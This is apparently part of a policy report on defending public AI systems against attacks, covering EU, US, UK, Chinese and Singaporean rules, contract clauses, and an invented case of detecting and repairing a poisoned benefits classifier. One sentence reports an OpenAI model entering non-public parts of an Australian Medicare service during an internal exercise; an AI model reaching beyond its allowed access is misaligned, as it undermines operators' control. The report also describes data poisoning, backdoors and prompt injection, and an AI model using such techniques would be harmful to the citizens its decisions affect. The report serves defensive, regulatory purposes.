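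The EU's AI Act of 2024 probably has the most specific binding rule on attacks against AI. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives, and to resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance. "Where appropriate", the supplier must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit the risk that their biased outputs become training data.

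The list covers most of the attacks that matter to the benefits ministry. It doesn't name prompt injection, although a hidden instruction presumably counts as an input designed to make the model err. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so standards bodies, regulators and eventually courts will have to decide what is appropriate.

The duty falls on the supplier, which the Act calls the "provider". It applies to foreign suppliers too, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. An operator that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider and takes on the same duties.

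Much depends on which systems the Act treats as high-risk. Its list includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits, so it probably covers the ministry's classifier. The model that reads claimants' letters is the part of the service most exposed to prompt injection, but it may be exempt. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example.

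A recent amendment has also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether many systems in critical infrastructure are high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a safety function is one the provider intends, and that systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency have no safety function. A company could describe its grid-balancing software as optimisation, even though an attacker might be able to use it to cause a blackout.

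### The postponed dates

The same amending law delayed the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before most of those rules were due to apply. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the benefits classifier, now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The 2028 date would apply to a scan-reading model that counts as part of a medical device.

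The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. That includes Article 15, in section 2, and the duty in section 3 for suppliers and the makers of their components to agree in writing what information and technical access each will provide. The hospital's software supplier will therefore wait just as long for a legal right to the developer's help.

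The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. Danish Standards says work on the standards, including those for cybersecurity, is continuing at a fast pace.

### Developers, products and essential services

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. Most must give documentation to the suppliers who build on their models, but developers of open-weight models can be exempt. Only developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, have a cybersecurity duty. They must protect the model and the machines it runs on, so the duty mainly covers theft and tampering. The developer of a medium-sized model that follows every hidden instruction in its input may therefore break none of these rules.

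The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to design these products securely and deal with weaknesses throughout their life. A high-risk AI product that meets the Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. A new provision aligning the two laws has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, although neither law's main requirements apply yet.

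The Cyber Resilience Act says that products should be sold without known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to a risk assessment. Dziemian and colleagues found no model that resisted every attack, so a strict reading would keep every agent off the market. Regulators will probably accept agents with good limits on what they can do, but suppliers can't yet be sure. The Act doesn't cover medical devices, which have their own law, or software that a ministry writes for its own use.

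| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in products |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Developers | Protection of the model and its machines, and control of systemic risks | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Secure design and repair of weaknesses | Fully from 11 December 2027 |
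| NIS2 | Operators in 18 sectors | Management of cyber risks, including those from direct suppliers | Through national laws, due in October 2024 |

NIS2 also requires operators to report serious incidents. It does not list attacks on AI, so a hospital could prepare for ransomware and pass an inspection without considering whether an attacker could make its triage model give wrong results.

### The Commission's Action Plan

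The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, has nine key actions but creates no new obligations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters that the focus was on enforcing existing rules, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

An EU capacity for evaluating models, due in 2027, is likely to be the most useful measure for buyers. Most of the leading bodies that test models before release are outside the EU, so European governments depend on foreign testers as well as foreign models. The new capacity will assess what models can do and whether the developer's protections work, but it will not certify products. The Commission can use the results when it enforces the AI Act. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access to systemic-risk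 models, fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market.

The plan also promises a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 to guide developers on giving European organisations access to models with advanced hacking skills. It should include contingency measures in case a supplier or a foreign government withdraws access, as happened with Fable and Mythos in June. The Record mentions similar American restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which were later lifted. The Commission does not appear to have published the Blueprint by early December. The guidance can't oblige an American company to keep serving a European power grid, but it may settle in advance who should contact whom and which models could serve as replacements.

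Very little of the plan concerns attacks on AI systems. One sentence in its twelve pages names poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection, which organisations are to address in line with the AI Act. The law postponing the relevant part of that Act is dated one day after the plan. The plan also mentions research projects on defending systems against attacks, including adversarial ones, and €200 million for AI-based security tools and the security of AI, with no breakdown between the two. None of the nine actions is specifically about preventing attackers from fooling systems such as a benefits classifier or a hospital model. The evaluation capacity could take on this work, and governments that want it to should tell the Commission before it writes the call for bids.

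### American strategy and orders

The United States has no general law like Article 15. In March, the White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which promises to secure "the data, infrastructure, and models that underpin U.S. leadership in AI". It also calls for a move away from "adversary vendors" and says that cyber defence should not become "a costly checklist". The strategy assigns no AI security duties to particular agencies or companies, and according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, it imposes no immediate compliance requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy.

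The White House followed on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It mostly addresses attacks carried out with AI. Agencies must set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. Developers may choose to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

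President Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version of the order in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), thinks the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Only ten days after the order ruled out licensing for releases, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence before foreigners could access Fable.

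### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also from June, does assign duties, but only to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. They must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system they depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

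To enforce this, the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. They must also speed up the purchase of models from several suppliers.

Several of its other provisions address attacks on AI. It gave agencies 120 days, or until about early October, to draw up baseline security practices and standard testing methods. Within the same period, they had to form voluntary partnerships with companies to protect advanced models, including from malicious distillation. The help could include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, staff vetting and better protection of data centres. This is close to the state support that Nevo argues for. Some of the testing methods may stay classified, in which case a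 hospital, for example, could not use them.

An allied government would like the same guarantee of continued use, but copying the contract language wouldn't secure it. When an American agency signs such a contract with an American company, the customer is part of the government that might order a withdrawal. If a foreign ministry signed one, the US Commerce Department could override the company's promise with a letter.

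### NIST's profile for everyone else

The main American document for other organisations is voluntary and unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks carried out with AI, each under the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Only the first of these subjects is about AI as a target, and it includes the supply chain, such as training data, as well as the system itself.

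The profile assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, so it is more practical for a bank than for a small clinic that has none. NIST is preparing more detailed controls to accompany it, including separate sets for generative AI, predictive AI and agents.

The preliminary draft of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* came out in December 2025. In mid-November 2026, the profile's page still gave its status as "Reviewing Comments". The consultancy KPMG (2026) thinks the profile may become a benchmark that regulators use to judge whether a company took reasonable care. If so, a voluntary document would gain some legal weight without a vote in Congress. Some sectors already have binding rules. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the US Food and Drug Administration a list of the devices' software components.

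### Britain, China and Singapore

The British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal, and it is unusually clear about who should do what. It distinguishes between developers, system operators and data custodians (whoever controls the data a system uses), and an organisation with several roles takes on the duties of each. Developers, for example, should publish hashes of the model components they release and treat a major update as a new model that needs new security tests. An organisation that uses a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice.

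ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. A buyer in any country can cite the standard in a contract, which makes its requirements binding on the supplier. The standard was not written to support the AI Act, so a supplier that follows it must separately show that it complies with Article 15 of the Act.

China regulates generative AI services offered to the public much more tightly, but with different aims. In 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee issued requirements that became the basis of a national standard, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use such requirements when deciding whether to register a service. Under the 2024 text, developers had to record where training data came from, keep training machines separate from those that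 serve users, monitor inputs for attacks and back up their models. A company that built on someone else's model had to choose one registered with the authorities, which gives the state a say over the whole supply chain.

Much of the standard is about forbidden content, including political content, and this affects how well it works against attackers. Developers had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen training items by hand, and 96 per cent of them had to be acceptable. In the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues poisoned, 250 documents would have been hidden among roughly 155 million of the same average length. The chance that such a sample includes even one of them is

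4,000 × 250 ÷ 155,000,000 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

A sample can find out whether a dataset is full of banned opinions, but it will almost certainly miss a backdoor.

Singapore, a small state that buys most of its AI abroad, combines voluntary guidelines with a narrow binding rule. Its Cyber Security Agency published the guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024, and they cover poisoning, evasion and theft across a system's life. In the same year, parliament amended the Cybersecurity Act to cover essential services that run on computers owned by someone else. The service provider remains responsible and must obtain legally binding commitments from the computers' owner. The amendment was not written for AI, but it is a good model for the hospital and its software supplier, and it needs no new agency.

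### Binding rules or voluntary codes

Companies object to binding rules because of their cost, much of which is fixed. If testing, records and audits cost €300,000 a year per product, a company with sales of €3 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of its sales on them, while a 30-person firm with sales of €3 million would spend 10 per cent. Some small firms would leave the market, and large ones would gain their customers. A state that wants more domestic suppliers could then end up more dependent on foreign ones.

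The usual response is to ease the rules for small firms, and the amended AI Act extends some of its relief to somewhat larger ones. This helps competition, but a firm's size is a poor guide to risk, since a firm of 30 people can supply 40 hospitals. It would be better to lower the cost of testing. If a public body tested the product and hospitals shared the result, the small firm would not have to hire its own red team. Alternatively, the firm could pass the whole €300,000 on to its 40 customers at €7,500 each, which a hospital might reasonably pay for a system that ranks patients.

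Rules also go out of date. The Commission proposed Article 15 in 2021, the year before Simon Willison named prompt injection, and the final text doesn't mention the attack. A law requiring one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke would have been worse, because suppliers would have had to keep paying for something that no longer worked. Article 15 avoids this by stating aims and leaving the methods to standards, but the standards were late, which delayed the law.

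Voluntary codes are quicker to write and revise than laws, and careful developers follow them. Anthropic, for example, limited outgoing traffic to protect its weights though no law required it. But a code has the least effect on careless suppliers, the ones the hospital needs protection from, and companies can weaken a voluntary scheme before it starts by threatening to stay out. Companies can also face government restrictions even where there are no rules written for AI. American officials had no licensing law for models, so they used export controls against Anthropic.

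A binding rule also achieves little if nobody enforces it. American federal agencies, for example, omitted some of the required risk information for most of their deployed "high-impact" systems. A country with few inspectors should keep its rules short enough for them to check compliance.

On balance, the duties most worth making binding are those that require suppliers to say which models are inside a product, keep records, allow tests, announce changes and report attacks. These duties cost much less than resisting every attack, they will not go out of date when attackers change their methods, and an inspector can tell whether a supplier has complied. Methods of defence are better left to codes. For the few systems whose failure could kill people, the regulator should also require an independent test with adapted attacks and revise the pass mark every year.

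### Clauses for a public contract

A government can write most of these duties into its own contracts without waiting for a law. The clauses should cover domestic suppliers too, because a government can fall out with a domestic supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

| Clause | What the supplier agrees to | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | List every model and dataset in the product, with hashes, and keep the list current | The supplier may know little about the base model's training data |
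| Testing | Let the buyer and a testing body attack the system before and during use, and share the results with other public bodies | The developer's terms may forbid it |
| Model changes | Give 30 days' notice and keep the old version available for 90 days | Urgent repairs can't wait |
| Incidents | Tell the buyer promptly about successful attacks and thefts, including those at other customers | The supplier may not notice them |
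| Continued service | Never disable, degrade or secretly change the system, and deposit a copy of the weights with a third party | The supplier has to obey its own government |
| Exit | Return the data, delete models adapted with it, hand over logs and prompts, and help with the move for six months | A bankrupt supplier cannot help |

These promises are worth little if the supplier can't keep them, so the contract should require it to obtain matching promises from the developer. A firm of 30 people has no power to demand them, but a government can negotiate once with each major developer and let every public supplier use the agreed terms. Small states could negotiate jointly. The Commission is already considering joint purchasing to secure access to the most capable models.

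The testing clause should name the testers' accounts and let the testers save the model's answers if they promise not to train another model on them. This specific wording is needed because many terms of service prohibit attempts to get around a model's safeguards, as red teams do, and a developer may mistake thousands of automated test prompts for distillation.

NSPM-11 calls for government approval of every material change, which would be too slow for most public services. If attackers find a way to make a benefits model pay false claims, the ministry will not want to wait for a committee to approve the repair. The contract can let the supplier install an urgent security fix at once, as long as the supplier tells the ministry within a day and the ministry can restore the old version. The ministry should then repeat the most important parts of its acceptance test, because even a genuine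 repair can make a model worse for some users, as Fable's new filter did.

Compensation is a weak substitute for continued service. Suppliers commonly limit their liability to a year's fees. With that limit, the ministry in the earlier letter-reading example could recover at most €48,750, or 13 per cent of its loss from 12 working days without the model. It might recover nothing, because contracts usually excuse a company that is obeying its own government's orders. A copy of the weights deposited with a third party is more useful, if the third party is outside the supplier's country and the ministry has machines that can run the model. Developers of the best closed models will probably refuse to deposit them at any price a ministry could pay. For those models, the clause can require only notice, and the ministry needs its own fallback.

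Not every contract needs all six clauses, and each one raises the price or drives away some bidders. A contract for a chatbot that gives out opening hours needs only the clauses on provenance and incident notice. For a hospital's triage model, the buyer should require all six and reject a cheaper bid that omits one.

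## Detecting attacks, restoring services and compensating people

A supplier can report an attack only after somebody notices it. An ordinary break-in may leave behind a strange login or an unfamiliar program, but a model that has been poisoned or given deceptive inputs only makes more mistakes. The housing-benefit classifier sends some honest claims to investigators every week, so a caseworker who sees another has no reason to suspect sabotage.

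### Signals that something is wrong

Suppose the classifier processes 40,000 claims a week and flags 3 per cent of them, or 1,200, for investigation. Someone then poisons its training data so that it distrusts the tenants of one housing association, who file 100 claims a week. It now flags 63 of those claims instead of 3, and the national total rises to 1,260. The standard deviation of that total is

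√(40,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 34 claims,

so a rise of 60 looks like a slightly busy week. For the association alone, the change is unmistakable. The ministry should therefore count the classifier's outputs by landlord, district and type of claim. If it watched 400 groups of 100 claims and looked into any group with nine or more flags, chance alone would cause one or two false alarms a week. The method fails if no group matches the attacker's target. A backdoor triggered by an odd combination of entries would probably escape it.

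Changes in the inputs can also be a sign of an attack. A gang probing the classifier may file a claim, withdraw it and file it again with one entry changed. But a factory closure or a new housing law also changes the claims people file, so staff can use an alarm of this kind only to decide where to look.

A simple check is to keep the previous version of the classifier running on the same claims without acting on its answers. If the two versions normally disagree on 1 per cent of claims and suddenly disagree on 60 per cent of the association's claims, there is good reason to suspect the latest retraining. This check doesn't work if both versions learned from the same poisoned records, and a patient attacker could spread the poisoned records over several retrainings.

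Complaints cost the least to collect. If one in 20 wrongly flagged tenants complains, the ministry receives three such complaints a week, which are easy to miss among hundreds of others unless someone sorts them by landlord. Fraudsters won't complain when their claims are paid, so the ministry also needs to check random claims that the classifier has passed. Suppose a backdoor lets through ten fraudulent claims a week and caseworkers thoroughly check 200 random ones. They have about a 5 per cent chance of checking at least one of the ten in any week, and a 93 per cent chance of doing so at some point in a year. At 15 minutes a claim, the checks take 50 hours a week.

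### What to record, and for how long

To investigate a suspected attack later, the ministry needs a record of what the classifier received for each claim, which version processed it, what score it gave and whether a caseworker overruled it. It also needs a dated copy of every training set, with the name of whoever changed each label. Storage is no obstacle, since 2 million claims a year at 10 kilobytes each take up 20 gigabytes.

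Privacy is the main limit on keeping logs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. Claims may mention illness or domestic violence, and a large log of them is also a target for theft. The AI Act will require suppliers and operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but if a poisoning attack is discovered only after eight months, a ministry that kept its logs for six could not re-examine the first two months.

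A reasonable compromise is to keep the records until the appeal period ends, replace names with codes, and have a separate office hold the key that links codes to names. The log can store a hash of each letter instead of a second copy. The hash is enough to prove which letter the model processed, as long as the original stays in the case file. When staff suspect an attack, they should suspend routine deletion immediately.

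### An invented poisoning, from complaint to closure

Suppose the ministry installs a retrained classifier in early March. In the fifth week, a tenant of the housing association complains that her rent money is late, and the call centre treats this as an ordinary delay. In the ninth week, a clerk notices that 12 complaints involve the same landlord. That afternoon, colleagues compare the new classifier with the previous version and find that the two disagree.

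First they preserve the evidence by copying the weights, training data, label history and logs to storage that the classifier's team cannot alter, since the culprit may be on that team. This takes less than an hour for a small classifier. A hospital should switch to its fallback before copying anything, because an hour's delay could harm a patient.

The ministry then switches the classifier off. Caseworkers can't read 40,000 claims a week, so it falls back on a list of simple rules that it used years ago, and provisionally pays the association's tenants whose claims are waiting. If investigators normally find fraud in 40 per cent of flagged claims, the classifier catches 480 frauds a week. If the rules catch half as many and each fraud costs €1,500, the fallback costs

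240 × 1,500 = €360,000 a week.

The label history shows that someone relabelled 400 honest past claims as "fraud" three weeks before the retraining. The changes came from one contractor's account while the contractor was on holiday, so someone had probably stolen the password, but nobody finds out who.

Staff find the affected decisions by running all 360,000 claims from the nine weeks through the previous version. The two versions disagree on about 3,600 claims for ordinary reasons and on another 540 because of the poisoning. Seven caseworkers review all 4,140, starting with the 540. At 15 minutes per claim, this takes 1,035 hours, or about four weeks.

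Staff restore the previous version in the eleventh week, after checking its training data against the hashes from when it was trained and searching for earlier changes by the same account. It was not trained on the newest kinds of fraud, but it works much better than the rules.

For the next version, the ministry restores the 400 labels from a dated copy and checks a sample of labels from every other account that could edit labels. It also leaves the unreviewed claims from the two weeks on the fallback rules out of the training data, because the rules missed about 480 frauds in that time and the database lists them as honest. The retrained classifier has to pass the acceptance test before it replaces the old one.

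Caseworkers reopen the tenants' cases without seeing the classifier's score, because the score might influence them. Paying the arrears settles most of these cases. Twelve tenants have received eviction notices and need someone to call the landlord that day.

Finally, the ministry publishes an account of what happened, how many people it affected and why it took nine weeks to discover. It should inform the public before this account is ready, although within the 24 hours that the Estonian doctrine allows, it might be able to say only that it has suspended the classifier. The case closes when every affected tenant has a decision, which may be months after the classifier is running again.

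### Why deleting the bad data is not enough

Removing the 400 records from the database does nothing to a classifier that has already learned from them. At each step t, training changes the weights w according to one or more records x:

w_(t+1) = w_t − η × g(w_t, x_t)

Here g is the gradient of the error and η sets the size of the step. Subtracting a poisoned record's step afterwards doesn't work either, because every later step started from weights that the record had already changed.

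The ministry can retrain its classifier from scratch in minutes, but retraining a large language model may take months. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, a process they call machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for a strict goal, which is that the repaired model should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without the part to be forgotten.

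Much of what researchers call unlearning only stops a model from giving certain answers. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which rewording a question or asking it in another language brought back the supposedly removed material. A little further training, or compressing the model, can also bring it back. A poisoned model that no longer responds to the known trigger after repair might still respond to a variation, so a buyer should ask a supplier that claims to have removed a poison how the repaired model compares with one that was never poisoned.

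Poisoning makes the problem harder because the victim rarely finds all of the bad data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even full retraining can then fail, because the remaining poison puts the trigger back. Suppose an attacker planted 1,000 documents in a language model's training data and the developer found 700. The remaining 300 exceed the 250 that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Existing repair methods also get rapidly worse when the defender has identified less than 80 per cent of the manipulated data, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026).

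Schoepf and Foster designed a method for defenders who have found only some of the poison. Repairing a model with it reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41 per cent, compared with 5.68 per cent for an earlier method. A similar loss in the benefits classifier would still mean about 28,000 more mistakes in 2 million claims, so retraining would be the better choice there.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, go further and repair a model without its training data. The defender collects a small set of examples with the suspected kind of corruption, trains a copy of the model on them so that the corruption gets stronger, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

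w_repaired = w − α × (w_corrupted copy − w)

The number α sets how far to go. In tests, this almost eliminated backdoors and did little damage to the model. The method would suit a ministry that has an open-weight model but not its training data. But the ministry has to know roughly what the corruption looks like, and a scanner may not have found the trigger.

None of these methods gives a ministry the assurance it would want before making decisions about people's rent. If the poisoned model is a large one that the ministry did not train, the ministry should switch to a different model, or to a version from before the poisoning if the supplier can show that one exists. Unlearning is more useful as a temporary repair when there is no replacement.

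### Reporting duties and the silent attack

Cyprus requires an early warning of a cyber incident within six hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026). NIS2 allows 24 hours for the early warning. Article 73 of the AI Act gives suppliers of high-risk AI systems between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on its type, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

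| Rule | First deadline | Would it cover the 400 changed labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus's rules | 6 hours | Probably, if the definition follows NIS2 |
| NIS2 | 24 hours | Probably, because someone altered data |
| GDPR | 72 hours | Probably, because the data were personal |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days | Only because of the harm to tenants |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Without undue delay | No, because the classifier is not such a model |

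All these deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, or later, so a six-hour deadline would have made no difference in the first nine weeks of the invented poisoning. Very short deadlines may discourage staff from looking closely at a suspicious pattern, because the time starts to run once they have a firm suspicion. It helps if there is no penalty for early warnings that turn out to be wrong. For systemic-risk models, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal notes).

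The definitions fit some silent attacks better than others. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. This doesn't require a break-in, so changed labels should count even if the culprit was authorised to log in. It is less clear whether a gang compromises the service's integrity by wording false claims so that the classifier passes them, because the gang alters no stored data and the computers work as designed.

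The reporting duty in Article 73 depends on the harm caused, not on whether a network was affected. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several listed harms, including death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Wrongly withholding rent money from one group of tenants could qualify. A backdoor that testers find before it harms anyone would not, although other users of the same model urgently need to know about it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system, but the warning comes only after serious harm has occurred.

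It is also unclear how much Article 73 requires today. Article 73 is outside the Act's third chapter, which contains all the postponed sections that Cuatrecasas lists. But one of those sections defines high-risk systems, so the duty to report probably has little practical effect before December 2027. A separate proposal to amend NIS2 and the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

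A better rule would require reporting of any deliberate manipulation of a model, its data or its inputs that changed real decisions, however the attacker got in. The rule should also cover any backdoor found in a model that others use. It should exclude failed attempts, because including them would have required ID.me alone to file more than 400 reports a day in the second half of 2020.

### Who passes the warnings on

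In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026, an official at CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A private association had launched its own body under the same name in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). A hospital that wants to report an attack could therefore easily contact the wrong one.

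The US government's newer initiatives mostly concern attacks carried out with AI. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group that shares software vulnerabilities found by AI systems. On 12 November, a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is close to expiring. CISA has been absent from public discussions of the task force, and Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) cites experts who say the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

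In January 2025, CISA published a voluntary process for sharing information about AI security (CISA, 2025). Private industry also has sharing centres, and IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using them. This seems right for operators, because a hospital already knows whom to call in its own sector. But one poisoned model may serve hospitals, banks and ministries, so three sector centres could each receive a single puzzling report. Someone has to compare reports across sectors, and a national cybersecurity agency could do this, so no new body would be needed. The most useful things to share are the hashes of malicious files, the wording of successful prompt injections and any recovered triggers, none of which normally requires naming a citizen.

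The main development between governments is the agreement the United States and China reached in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) report the agreement, which came with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either government could use the channel to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

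The channel could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it will probably do little for a benefits ministry. Neither government is likely to use it to admit to a poisoning attack. Other countries are not part of it, though incidents can affect them. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. Australia would need its own arrangement to hear about such an event quickly.

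### Putting things right for the people affected

The ministry should write to each of the 540 tenants to explain that it may have wrongly delayed their claim because someone manipulated its software. They should not have to apply for a review, since the ministry already knows who they are and many will not realise that a model was involved. A person with the authority to change the decision should then review each case.

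EU law gives the tenants some of this. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have significant effects, and requires safeguards where a law permits such decisions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on the score. The ministry therefore can't avoid the rule merely by having a caseworker give final approval.

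Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage, including distress, that results from a breach of the regulation. In another 2023 case, about the publication of data that hackers had taken from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that an agency cannot escape liability just because an outsider caused the damage. The agency has to prove that its security was appropriate, although a successful attack does not by itself show that it wasn't. If the ministry's contractor protected its accounts with only a password, the tenants would have a fairly strong case. If the security was good and the attacker got in anyway, they might receive only their arrears.

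The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data caused by defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect in a triage product lets an attacker hide a stroke, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the attacker. The directive doesn't help someone whose benefit payment arrived late.

When nobody can identify the attacker, the state should pay the victims first and then try to recover the money from a negligent contractor or an insurer. The tenants did not choose the classifier and could not have protected it. Public compensation may make suppliers careless, so the state needs to pursue them afterwards even when the sums are small.

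A flat payment is often cheaper than measuring each person's loss. If assessing one tenant's claim takes six hours of staff time at €37.50 an hour, it costs €225, more than a flat payment of €200. Paying €200 to each of the 540 tenants costs €108,000. Those with larger losses, such as the twelve facing eviction, should be able to ask for more. The Netherlands used a similar approach on a far larger scale when it offered €30,000 each to parents whom its tax authority had wrongly pursued over childcare benefits. Working out who qualified still took years, even though that case didn't involve an attacker.

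### Measuring whether the strategy works

A government needs figures to judge its strategy, but officials can improve most of these figures without protecting anyone better.

| Measure | What it should reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | How long attacks do harm unnoticed | It leaves out attacks that nobody has found |
| Time on the fallback | How quickly a service recovers | It rewards restoring a model before anyone has checked it |
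| Decisions corrected | Whether victims get what they are owed | It goes up when attacks get bigger |
| Exercises completed | Whether staff are ready | It counts an easy rehearsal the same as a hard one |

Better monitoring can even make the first figure worse. Suppose a ministry finds ten obvious attacks in a year, each after two days. The next year it finds ten more like them, and its new monitoring also uncovers two silent ones that had been running for 200 days. The average time to detect rises from 2 days to

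(10 × 2 + 2 × 200) ÷ 12 = 35 days.

It is better to publish the longest cases separately, along with how staff discovered each one, because a minister who looked only at the average might cancel the monitoring.

The number of corrected decisions means little without the number of wrong ones. Correcting 500 is excellent if the attack affected 540 people but poor if it affected 5,000. The ministry should report time on the fallback together with its cost and whether the restored model passed its tests. In the invented case, each week on the fallback cost €360,000, so there would have been strong pressure to cut the checks short.

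Exercises can help estimate how many attacks go unnoticed. A red team could plant 20 manipulations in a realistic copy of the system without telling the staff who monitor it. If the staff find 12, the detection rate is 60 per cent, although with so few trials the true rate could be from about 36 to 81 per cent. A ministry that had found six real attacks that year would then estimate that about ten had occurred, with a range of about seven to 17. The true number may well be higher, because the estimate assumes that real attackers are no better at hiding than the red team.
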